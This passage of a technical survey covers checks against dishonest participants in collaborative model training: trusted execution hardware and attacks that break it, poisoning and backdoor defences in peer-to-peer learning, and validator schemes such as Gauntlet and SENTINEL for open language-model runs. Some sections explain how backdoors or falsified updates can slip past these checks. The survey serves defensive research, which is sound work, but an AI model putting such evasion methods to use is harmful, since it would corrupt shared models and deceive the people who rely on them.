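These methods are of little use for phones. Eichner and colleagues note that TEEs are "not widely available" on users' devices, and that the training code has to fit into apps that other companies may have built and whose code they may keep secret. Many phones have a TEE for tasks such as storing keys, but phone makers generally don't let ordinary apps run their own programs in it.

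Phone platforms offer a weaker check. Google's Play Integrity lets an app's server verify that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a certified Android device, and Apple's App Attest does much the same for apps on Apple devices. Google's older system for federated learning used an Android check of this kind to keep out imitation devices and apps.

The platform vouches for the app or device at the time of the check, not for a particular calculation. The server receives no signed link between the model it sent, the phone's data and the update that came back. An attacker who can change the app's memory while it runs may therefore alter an update after the phone has passed. The check still makes Sybil identities harder to create, because an attacker needs real phones or a way to imitate them, but it does not stop a content farm from typing false text into hundreds of genuine phones.

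### Moving the TEE to the server

A TEE can also run on the server. In Meta's *Papaya* (2021), phones compute their own updates, and a TEE on the server helps to add them up without revealing any of them to Meta. Before uploading, each phone checks an attestation that the TEE is running the published code. In SEAR, another system of this type, the TEE combines the updates in a way that also defends against Byzantine clients. A TEE can compare individual updates while hiding them from the server's operator, so robust aggregation no longer conflicts with privacy, but a client can still invent its update.

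Google has gone further with the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, in which phones no longer compute gradients at all:

1. The phone selects its training examples. It fetches an encryption key and a policy that names the programs allowed to use the data.
2. The phone checks that the key comes from a key service in a TEE, and that a public log lists both the service's software and the policy.
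3. It encrypts the examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to TEEs that run a program named in the policy.
5. These TEEs compute the gradients, train the model with the noise that differential privacy requires, and release only the protected results.

The training data now leave the phone, which federated learning was originally meant to avoid. Google's researchers have since defined federated learning by the control participants keep over their data, not by where the computation happens.

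Google has used the system to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Daly and colleagues compare it with the older system, in which phones did the training:

| | Older system | TEE-based system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Training time for an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss of the English model (lower is better) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

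Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during the 38 days of training, only 24% finished a task under the older system. 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The new system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed to finish.

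In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new English model did about as well as the old one on measures such as typing speed, so the main gains were in privacy and training time. The models have had at most 10 million parameters so far, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the TEEs.

Daly and colleagues name verifiable privacy, training speed, accuracy and device coverage as the system's aims. The design implies that it also defends against dishonest clients, although they do not present it that way. Because the phone does not compute the gradient, client A can no longer skip steps, flip a sign or report −3.5, and it has almost no work left to avoid by free-riding.

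A can now interfere only by supplying false data. If it uploads an invented example, the server will correctly compute the gradient for it. The program can then limit the length of that gradient, as differential privacy normally requires, and A cannot skip this step, as it could if the step ran on its own phone. The program could also test each upload for impossible values or repeated text. The system allows a company to keep such tests secret if they process each user's data separately. However, the engineers cannot read the examples, so they could not tell whether a plausible sentence came from a real conversation or a content farm.

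Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations that distrust one another could also process their data centrally in TEEs. This would be much simpler for hospitals than running and checking training at every site, but they would have to send encrypted patient records off-site.

### Attacks on current hardware

All these systems assume that the TEE works as intended, but researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix presented an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it uses a device costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With the attestation keys, they could also make AI programs appear to run in Nvidia's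 protected mode when they were running outside it. A client with such a key could sign a valid report for any update.

Researchers published three more attacks in 2026: De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop*, *Mior* and *SKYFALL*. They differ in the access an attacker needs and in what the attacker gains.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the machine | Extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD systems |
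| DDRop | Physical access and control of the server | Makes protected programs use outdated data; forges attestations on Intel TDX |
| Mior | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Reads and changes protected memory on AMD SEV-SNP; forges attestations |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the machine | Reads data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors |

Exclaves are designed to protect integrity even when data leaks, so an attack that only reads data should do them little harm. Mior is more serious because it lets an attacker change protected memory and forge reports. An exclave on a vulnerable AMD machine would then lose its integrity guarantee, which is the only one it offers.

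Intel and AMD respond differently to physical attacks than to flaws in their processors. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Both regard attacks that require physical access as outside what these products protect against. AMD did register SKYFALL as a security vulnerability, and the DDRop team coordinated its publication with both companies. DDRop exploits a basic gap in the design. The processor can verify that its memory is encrypted, but not that the contents are current.

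Attestation can also mislead a user even when the chip is sound. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can secretly divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

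The attested program may also contain errors. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a break-in at NEAR AI, a company that runs language models in TEEs. In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in software inside the TEE to run malicious code. A volunteer review months earlier had found that the relevant controls had no password, but it had not identified the steps the attacker used. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for such errors, but they may not find them.

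### Why the owner is the hardest case

When a client trains in its own TEE, the party with a reason to cheat also owns the machine. It can open the case, attach a device and attempt the attack as often as it likes without anyone noticing. A company that wants to damage a competitor's model can afford equipment that costs less than $1,000, and perhaps a free-rider can too if the rewards are high. After extracting an attestation key, the owner can sign false reports every round until someone discovers the theft and blocks the key.

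A client-side TEE is more useful against an intruder. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network from another country may be able to replace the training software, but cannot attach a device to the server's memory. Deposits do not deter such an attacker, but attestation would expose the changed program. This protection fails if the intruder can use an attack that needs only software, such as Mior, so the hospital has to keep its hardware and firmware up to date.

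In Google's system, phone owners have no physical access to the machines that compute the gradients, so breaking a TEE at home would not help a dishonest client. The data centre's operator does have access. It has no obvious reason to falsify the gradients of a model it wants to use, but it might want to read the uploaded data. Moving the work to the server therefore means that a broken TEE threatens the participants' privacy instead of the model. Eichner and colleagues do not claim that their design resists physical attacks, because they know of no remedy. They argue that the data stay private as long as either the hardware remains secure or nobody abuses the rest of the platform.

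## How do participants check one another without a server?

Google's system requires an operator that millions of phone owners will trust with their encrypted data. Hospitals that cannot agree on an operator can instead train by *gossip*, in which each peer alternates between training on its own data and taking a weighted average of its model and its neighbours' models.

Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D form a ring, so that A exchanges models with B and D but not with C. Each hospital gives equal weight to its own model and its two neighbours' models. If they exchange twice without further training, their single parameters change as follows:

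| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| After one exchange | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After two exchanges | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Nobody calculates the overall mean of 0.45, but all four models approach it.

### Surrounded and misled

A peer sees only its neighbours, so malicious peers can outnumber honest ones among those neighbours even if they are rare in the whole network. In a network of 16 peers with three neighbours each, two malicious peers make up 12.5% of the total but form a majority of the neighbours of any peer connected to both. If the malicious peers are placed at random, a given honest peer has about a 3% chance of being connected to both, but attackers who can choose their neighbours can arrange it.

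A malicious peer can also send different models to different neighbours. After the training step above, suppose D sends −0.3 to A and 1.5 to C. A then computes (0 + 0.3 − 0.3)/3 = 0, and C computes (0.3 + 0.9 + 1.5)/3 = 0.9. Both end up with the same models they had before the exchange. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, call this a dissensus attack. It would not work with a server, because D could send only one number and every client would get the same model back.

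He and colleagues also prove that no defence can fully compensate for a peer's limited view. Two large groups of honest peers might be joined by a single link, with one malicious peer linked to each group. Everyone in the first group holds the value 0. In one scenario, the second group also holds 0, and the malicious peer pretends to belong to a third group that holds 1. In the other, the second group holds 1, and the malicious peer pretends to belong to a group that holds 0. In both scenarios, the first group sees one link to a group with 0 and one to a group with 1. The right average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so any method is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. A server with 200 honest clients would count the malicious peer only once, so its plain mean would be off by only 0.005 in the first scenario.

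### Clipping towards one's own model

He and colleagues' defence, ClippedGossip, is a version of centred clipping in which each peer uses its own model as the reference point:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) · min(1, τ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

Here xᵢ is peer i's model, Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to neighbour j, and τ is the clipping threshold. With τ = 0.5 in the ring, D can move A's value by at most 0.5/3, or about 0.17, per exchange. But clipping would not change D's false value of −0.3, because it is no further from A's value than B's honest 0.3 is.

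The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, δ, is the largest share of weight that any honest peer gives to malicious neighbours. The second, γ, measures how well the honest peers are connected, from 0 for a network in separate pieces to 1 if everyone is linked to everyone. The error that remains after training is at most proportional to

δ · ζ² / γ²

where ζ² is again the variance among honest clients' gradients. With γ = 1 this has the same form as the limit for training with a server. One of the test networks, a small grid, had γ = 0.131, which makes the bound 58 times larger.

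Because δ measures weight rather than the number of peers, the total number of malicious peers matters little. In one test, five honest peers with similar data formed a ring, and 11 malicious peers attached themselves to it. One honest peer had three malicious neighbours and two honest ones, so it had no honest majority even counting itself. Training failed with the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the models), but succeeded with ClippedGossip.

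Robust aggregation rules can fail in a sparse network even without attackers. Lie He and colleagues joined two groups of ten honest peers by one link and gave one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. The trimmed mean, the geometric median and a third defence reached only about 50% accuracy, because the peers at the link discarded the one model that came from the other group. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging.

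In further tests, two malicious peers joined networks of nine or ten honest ones, and ClippedGossip gave the best results against four kinds of attack. These networks were less well connected than He and colleagues' example of a provably safe network (γ = 0.35, δ = 10%), so the proof does not guarantee these results. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) reports that a stronger attacker, who knew every message in the network, broke ClippedGossip. One malicious peer among nine could make everyone's model useless or cut a chosen peer off from the others' knowledge.

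### Choosing between two groups of neighbours

A peer can also use its own model to decide whom to exclude. DFL-Dual, which Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, does this in every round:

1. The peer measures how far apart its neighbours' models are. It also reconstructs a small artificial data set from each model's latest change and measures how far apart these data sets are. It combines the two distances.
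2. For each model, including its own, it sorts the other models into a near and a far group. It keeps whichever group points in a more similar direction to its own model on average, and scores the model by its total distance to that group.
3. It sorts all the models into two groups by score, again picks the group more similar to its own model, and averages only that group.

Clustering alone would separate two groups without showing which is honest. The peer uses its own model as a *trust anchor* to identify the honest group, even if that group is the smaller one.

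Sun and colleagues tested DFL-Dual with ten peers that held very different data, six of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, DFL-Dual reached 49% accuracy when the malicious peers flipped labels, compared with 50% without an attack. Six other methods reached at most 35% under the same attack. In one backdoor attack, the backdoor worked 4% of the time under DFL-Dual and at least 53% of the time under the others. On two simpler image collections, backdoors rarely worked against DFL-Dual even with eight malicious peers, as long as the two honest ones were neighbours. DFL-Dual also withstood attackers who imitated honest models on all three measures.

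These results need some caution. One entry for a competing method is probably a misprint, because it shows 98% accuracy under attack on a task where training without an attack reached 85%. Sun and colleagues do not compare DFL-Dual with peers that train alone, although a peer with one honest neighbour may gain little from the exchange. The anchor also favours peers with similar data, so a hospital could exclude the children's hospital it would learn most from.

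### Do the neighbours find the same backdoor?

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a method that looks for backdoors that respond to a small visible pattern, or *trigger*, such as a square in the corner of a photograph. A peer that receives a model searches for a small change to its own test images that makes the model assign them all to one class. If the peer finds a change that works often enough, it suspects a backdoor.

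This test alone raises far too many false alarms. If an honest peer has mostly cat pictures, its model leans towards "cat", and a neighbour can easily find a pattern that makes the model answer "cat". The neighbour therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what triggers they found. If the backdoor is real, they should all recover roughly the same square in the same corner. False triggers depend on each neighbour's own data, so they look unrelated. The neighbour rejects the model only if at least κ others report a similar trigger, and it permanently excludes a sender after repeated rejections.

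Biswas and colleagues tested networks of 16 peers with three neighbours each and two attackers. The table compares ARGUS with Multi-Krum and with an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor success | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
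| None | 35.3% | 78.0% | 28.3% | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5% | 17.8% | 37.3% | 0% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% | 6.9% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Ideal | 48.4% | 0.1% | 48.2% | 0% |

On the same CIFAR-10 data, peers that acted on their own suspicions rejected 82% of all models. Asking the neighbours reduced this to 14%, close to the 12.5% that came from attackers. In the CIFAR-10 tests used for the theoretical analysis, ARGUS wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest models and accepted 20% of malicious ones per round. Repeated checks make up for the misses. Biswas and colleagues calculate that after 50 rounds a peer has almost certainly excluded a malicious neighbour, while the probability that it has excluded a given honest one is at most 0.02%. This assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. With the correlations they measured, both error probabilities stay below 1%.

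Choosing κ is difficult in such a sparse network because a sender has only two neighbours besides the one who asks. One malicious neighbour can protect the sender by staying silent if κ = 2, or confirm a false alarm if κ = 1 and it can guess what the trigger looked like. The attackers in the tests sent random triggers, which is a weak way to frame someone.

ARGUS also relies on the sender giving all its neighbours the same model. If an attacker planted the backdoor in only one neighbour's copy, the others could not confirm it, although neighbours could expose this by comparing hashes of the models they received. Finally, the method finds only backdoors triggered by small added patterns. It would not find the earlier backdoor for cars in front of striped backgrounds, because the stripes are part of the scene.

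### Recomputing one another's gradients

When all peers can access the same training data, they can check the computation itself. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for this case. With 16 peers, one step works like this:

1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into 16 parts, and broadcasts a signed hash of every part.
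2. It sends the first part to peer 1, the second to peer 2, and so on. The recipients check the parts against the hashes. If a peer signs two contradictory hashes, the others ban it.
3. Each peer combines the 16 versions of its part by centred clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or influence. They use it to test the combined parts and to choose one or more *validators*.
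5. Each validator skips its own next gradient. Instead, it recomputes the gradient of a randomly chosen peer and compares the hashes.
6. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses that peer, and everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

With the work split this way, each peer sends and receives only about one gradient's worth of data, plus some short messages. But a peer can falsify the part it combines. The test in step 4 exposes this, because the clipped differences from a correct result add up to zero. For the earlier updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.8 with τ = 1, the correct result is 0.55, and the clipped differences are −0.45, −0.35, −0.25, 0.05 and 1. If the peer reported 0.8 instead, they would add up to −1. For long vectors, each peer broadcasts only how far its clipped difference points in a random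 direction, and these numbers must add up to zero.

Some violations, such as refusing to send a part, leave no proof. A peer affected by such a violation can have the offender removed, but only by leaving too. If 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them uses this rule to remove an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The malicious peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With one validator per step, an honest peer has about a 4% chance of checking a given attacker at each step, and catching all seven should take about 37 steps on average. In the experiments, it usually took fewer than 150. On CIFAR-10, one validator and strong clipping were enough for training to recover from five of six attacks. The sixth, which shifts gradients only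 slightly, required two validators, or an eighth of all the computing power. Without attacks, strong clipping reduced the final accuracy by 0.6%.

The protocol also worked for ALBERT-large, a language model. In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious, and the others banned them all within 100 to 150 steps. Training caught up with the attack-free run after about 150 steps, though there was only one run for each of two attacks. None of the tests involved a backdoor. An attacker who falsifies a single gradient would escape the check about 96% of the time, as in other replay audits, leaving clipping as the only protection.

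The protocol's assumptions are strict:

- Every peer can access all the training data.
- Every peer can contact every other peer.
- Fewer than half of the peers are malicious.

The seed chooses the batch from shared data and everyone knows the correct labels, so a peer that trains on flipped labels fails the check. The protocol therefore covers the ownership claim as well as the execution claim. But hospitals with confidential records cannot use it, because it requires shared data. Comparing hashes also requires gradients that match to the last digit, which different graphics processors do not produce without special software. In the 16-machine language-model test, all the machines had the same type of processor.

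Gorbunov and colleagues add a rule for newcomers. Each newcomer must compute gradients, but nobody uses them until the newcomer has passed enough random checks. One machine cannot keep up this work for many identities, so an attacker needs more computing power to run many Sybil identities. The researchers offer this rule as a heuristic, without a proof.

### Does removing the server make detection harder?

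Raynal and colleagues argue that decentralised learning is always less robust than learning with a server. Their main reasons come from what each side can see and send. Suppose there are 100 participants, and in the decentralised case each has four neighbours:

| | With a server | Among peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates available for comparison | Up to 100 | 5, including the peer's own |
| Weight of one malicious participant | 1% | 20% for each neighbour |
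| What it can send | One update | A different model to each neighbour |
| What it can observe | The combined model | Each neighbour's model |
| Reference for judging updates | The server's test data, if any | The peer's own data and model |

More links between peers reduce an attacker's weight but increase traffic. In an experiment with nine peers and plain averaging, Raynal and colleagues found that a ring was the most vulnerable network and a fully connected one the least. Even the fully connected network did worse than a setup with a server, because the attacker could still send each peer a different model.

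"Always" goes too far. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, signed hashes reach everyone, so an attacker cannot send inconsistent messages unnoticed. The comparison also assumes an honest server, which some participants do not want to rely on. The argument is convincing for sparse networks without such broadcasts.

Privacy makes detection harder. Neighbours see each other's models directly, so a peer that wants to protect its data has to add noise to its model before sending it. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) proves error bounds for robust rules applied to these noisy models. A rule's error, compared with a proper average of the honest models, is at most ρ times the largest distance of an honest model from that average, where ρ depends on the rule and the network. If ρ = 0.5 and noise increases the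 largest distance from 0.2 to 1, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The bound rises less for a rule with a smaller ρ, so Ye and colleagues recommend considering ρ when choosing a rule.

Palanciyan's TU Delft master's thesis, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning* (2025), used simulations to study how privacy protection affects the detection of attackers. Stronger protection often led to both more false alarms and more missed attackers, because noise and masks obscure the statistics that detectors use.

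Peers can avoid part of this conflict by acting as the server together. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the peers randomly select a committee large enough that it almost certainly has an honest majority. Each peer submits only one update, split into secret pieces for the committee, which applies a robust rule such as centred clipping inside MPC. The committee can therefore compare all the updates without any member reading them. With 1,000 peers and a model of 100,000 parameters, combining the updates took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. The committee does not check how a peer computed its update, so a free-rider could still submit an invented one.

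## What checks work when strangers train a language model together?

Open training runs usually have no secret data, unlike runs among hospitals, which have to keep their records from one another. The participants train on public web text, and the organiser decides who trains on which part. A checker can therefore read a participant's data, test the participant's update on that data, or repeat the participant's work. But the checker lacks computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which every participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each round. A checker that repeated all their work would need as much hardware as the participants combined.

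Recomputing a random sample, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, takes far less compute than recomputing everything, but everyone then has to run exactly the same computation. Covenant-72B instead measures how much each update improves the model, and pays participants accordingly.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

The scoring system is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in digital tokens. Anyone can join without approval or identification. In every round, the participants upload their updates to online storage, and a machine called a *validator* scores them:

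1. The validator runs quick checks on many participants. The update has to arrive on time and in the right format, and the participant's copy of the model has to be up to date.
2. It picks five participants at random. It applies each of their updates separately to the current model and measures how far the model's loss, or prediction error, falls on random training text.
3. It repeats this measurement on the text that it had assigned to that participant for the round.
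4. It ranks the five by their improvement on the random text and adjusts a lasting rating for each.
5. It combines the results into a score. The 15 participants with the highest scores contribute equally to the new model.
6. It publishes every participant's share of the payment on the blockchain.

For the check in step 1, each participant sends two values from every block of parameters. In the first run, the participants kept only the sign of the combined update, so every parameter moved up or down by the same small amount each round. If that amount is 0.001 and a participant's values differ from the validator's by 0.002 on average, its model is about two rounds behind, which is within the limit of three. A free-rider can pass this check easily, because it only has to hold the current model.

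The improvement in step 2 is

L(w) − L(w − β · Δ)

Here L is the loss, w the current model, Δ the submitted update and β a step size. The validator uses a smaller step than in training because one participant's update is noisier than the average of 15. The test takes little computation. If the validator measures the loss on 100,000 tokens of random text and 100,000 of assigned text, both before and after applying the update, it runs 400,000 tokens through the model. In Covenant-72B, a participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as measuring the loss, so the test would need about 1% of the computation used for the training it checks.

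Step 3 is meant to catch participants who copy. Everyone can see the uploaded updates, so a free-rider could download a good one and submit it before the round closes. Suppose an update lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98 on the random text and from 3.00 to 2.97 on the assigned text. The larger improvement on the assigned text suggests that the participant trained on it, and the validator records +1. In the opposite case it records −1. It keeps a running average μ of these results:

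new μ = γ · μ + (1 − γ) · (result)

With γ = 0.9, ten results of +1 in a row raise μ from 0 to 0.65. A copied update should improve both texts about equally, so a copier gets +1 and −1 about equally often and its μ stays near 0. The final score is μ times the participant's rating, so a copier earns little even if the copied update is excellent. Each failed quick check also multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value.

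The rating in step 4 depends only on the order of the five participants. Lidin and colleagues found that the improvements varied too much between rounds, even for a participant that never changed its method. They therefore treat each test as a five-player match and use OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

### Payment by score

The validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and pays participants in proportion to the squares. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1 and 9, so the three participants receive nothing, 10% and 90% of the total payment.

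The squaring is supposed to discourage Sybil identities. Someone with ten processors should earn more by producing one strong update than by registering ten weak participants. Leaving aside the subtraction of the lowest score, this works only if scores grow faster than the square root of computing power. At exactly that rate, one participant with ten processors would earn the same as ten participants with one each would earn together. At a slower rate, splitting up would earn more. The ratings depend on rank, so nothing guarantees that they grow fast enough.

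The assigned text should also expose people who register twice and submit the same update under both names. But such a person could train a single update on both assigned texts. That update would probably improve the model more on each assigned text than on random text, though by a smaller margin, so it might pass both tests.

Under a deposit scheme, a participant who fails an audit loses money, whereas Gauntlet stops paying participants whose updates do not help. Both methods deter free-riders more than saboteurs.

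### Two runs with open participation

The first Gauntlet run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Participants received a standard training script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but they were free to change it. The organisers could not observe how much text anyone used, but they estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. On three standard tests, the model scored within half a percentage point of one that they had trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. During the first half of training, its loss fell faster than the conventional model's, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that participants processed extra data or tuned their settings.

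Covenant-72B was much larger, with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for 20 minutes per round, and exchanging the updates took another 70 seconds. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. The table compares Covenant-72B with two models that companies or research groups trained in data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
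| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Open participation evidently did not ruin the training. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so the comparison gives little evidence of how an open run would do against current models. The training texts also differed.

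On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9. The organisers accepted at most 20 updates per round, and this cap alone would have excluded at least 4.4 of the other 7.5, so exclusion does not show that a participant cheated. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filters out updates that seem poor or copied, but they give no figures for copying or sabotage. They call 70 a lower limit on the number of people involved, because an identity can change hands. The true number could still be lower, since one person can hold several identities.

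Not every open project checks its contributors in this way. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, from 2026, is a language model with about 658 million parameters that volunteers are meant to train together from random starting weights. The project publishes a hash of each weight file so volunteers can check that their download hasn't been altered, but its description of the model mentions no check on what they send back.

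### What a good score shows

A high Gauntlet score shows that a participant's updates reduced the loss on the validator's text. It does not show that the participant carried out the prescribed training, and Gauntlet's designers did not intend it to. They argue that a replay audit would reject a participant who used more data than prescribed, even if the extra data improved the update. In their simulations, a participant that trained on twice as much text received a higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds out of date received a lower one. The simulations did not include copying or sabotage.

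A useful update can also contain something harmful. Suppose an honest update would lower the loss by 0.020, and adding a backdoor reduces this improvement by 0.001. The attacker's update still lowers the loss by 0.019, and the attacker perhaps loses a place in the ranking. The validator would detect the backdoor only if the validator's test text happened to contain the trigger.

A participant with a good record can do damage in a single round, because the validator may not test them again before a bad update enters the model. The organisers therefore limited the size of each contribution, as in norm clipping. In the first run, they scaled all updates to the same length before averaging them, and in Covenant-72B they scaled them relative to the median length. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice, but they don't say how many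 there were or what they did.

Keeping only the sign of the combined update, as in the first run, limits how far any parameter can move per round, but it also magnifies small values. If 14 updates cancel out for one parameter, even a tiny value in the fifteenth determines which way that parameter moves.

Participants also have to trust the validator. Bittensor allows several validators to score the same participants, and each must put up tokens that it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. In the first run, however, the validator with the most tokens at stake decided alone which 15 updates to use and also supplied the model to newcomers.

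### When each participant holds only part of the model

Gauntlet requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers when the model is large. In *pipeline parallelism*, the organiser instead divides the model's layers into stages and gives each participant one stage. A participant receives intermediate results, called *activations*, from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes the output on. The last stage calculates the error, and gradients then travel back through the stages.

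In a single pipeline, nobody else computes the same layers, which removes the usual basis for comparing participants. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a participant that receives only zeros therefore cannot tell whether the previous one cheated. Any error also passes through all the later stages, where it may grow and make honest participants look guilty.

To avoid running everything twice, *SENTINEL* places trusted *verifiers* between the stages. All traffic passes through them, but they do little calculation and can run on ordinary processors. Several participants work on each stage with different batches of text. For every stage, the verifier keeps a running average m of their activations:

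new m = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · (average of the current activations)

It then measures how far each participant's activations are from this average, using four measures of distance. One counts how many values have the opposite sign. It does the same for the gradients on their way back.

The verifier sets its limits from recent honest distances. Suppose their median is 1.0 and the middle half of them lie between 0.9 and 1.2. The standard rule takes the width of this range, 0.3, multiplies it by 1.5 and flags any distance more than 0.45 from the median. A distance of 1.6 would count as a violation. So would a distance of 0, so a free-rider could not pass by sending back the running average. The verifier adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

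Five violations trigger a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A distance 100 times the limit triggers an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a participant, it notifies the verifiers further along so that they do not wrongly flag the later stages.

### How well SENTINEL detected tampering

In the main tests, the researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight. They measured detection by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of banned machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that the verifiers banned. The score is 100% only if both shares are 100%.

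| Test | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations replaced by zeros (0.6B) | 100% | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Signs of all gradients reversed (0.6B) | 0% | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped (0.6B) | 0% | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| Mixed attacks (0.6B) | 88% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Mixed attacks on activations (4B, 176 machines) | 80% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

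Without verification, replacing activations with zeros raised the loss to 11.8, so SENTINEL prevents the worst damage. It needs the running average to do this. When the researchers compared activations only with the current step's average, more than three quarters of the banned machines in one test were honest, and the loss rose to 6.2. SENTINEL also caught attackers who kept their own running average and drifted slowly away from it.

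According to the paper's summary, F1 scores are consistently above 90%. In the main results, they exceed 90% in 16 of the 24 tests with a single type of attack, but not in the tests with mixed attacks. In the largest test, the verifiers missed almost a third of the malicious machines. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they caught every machine that sent outdated activations, but five out of eight bans were of honest machines.

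The researchers argue that undetected attacks have a negligible effect. They prove that if tampering stays below the verifier's limit, training still ends near a good solution, at a distance proportional to that limit. The tests support this only in part. Undetected attacks did far less harm than most of the detected ones would have done, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. Only about one machine in 16 was attacking at any time in these tests. A smaller deviation was also not always less harmful, since flipping 1% of the signs did more damage than reversing them all.

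All the attacks aimed to disrupt training, so the results do not cover backdoors. SENTINEL also depends on several assumptions:

- The verifiers are trustworthy and see all the traffic between stages.
- Honest machines run the first and last stages, which handle the text and calculate the loss.
- Every machine is honest during a warm-up period, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the tests.
- Fewer than half of the machines in each stage are malicious.

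An organiser can try to satisfy the last condition by assigning machines to stages at random. For p stages of d machines each, the paper proves that every stage has an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious machines is at most

p · (d/2 − √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)))

With 16 stages of 100 machines each and ε = 1%, the formula allows 492 malicious machines, or 31%. With eight machines per stage, as in the main tests, the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. If a quarter of 128 machines were malicious and all were randomly assigned to stages of eight, at least one stage would contain four or more malicious machines over 80% of the time. The tests avoided this problem because the researchers placed a fixed number of malicious machines, two or three, in every stage.

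### Did the right model write this text?

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among strangers. The model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a program grades them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the good ones. Writing the answers takes most of the computing power, and participants can do it independently. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way, using strangers' computers to generate the answers and trusted machines to calculate the gradients.

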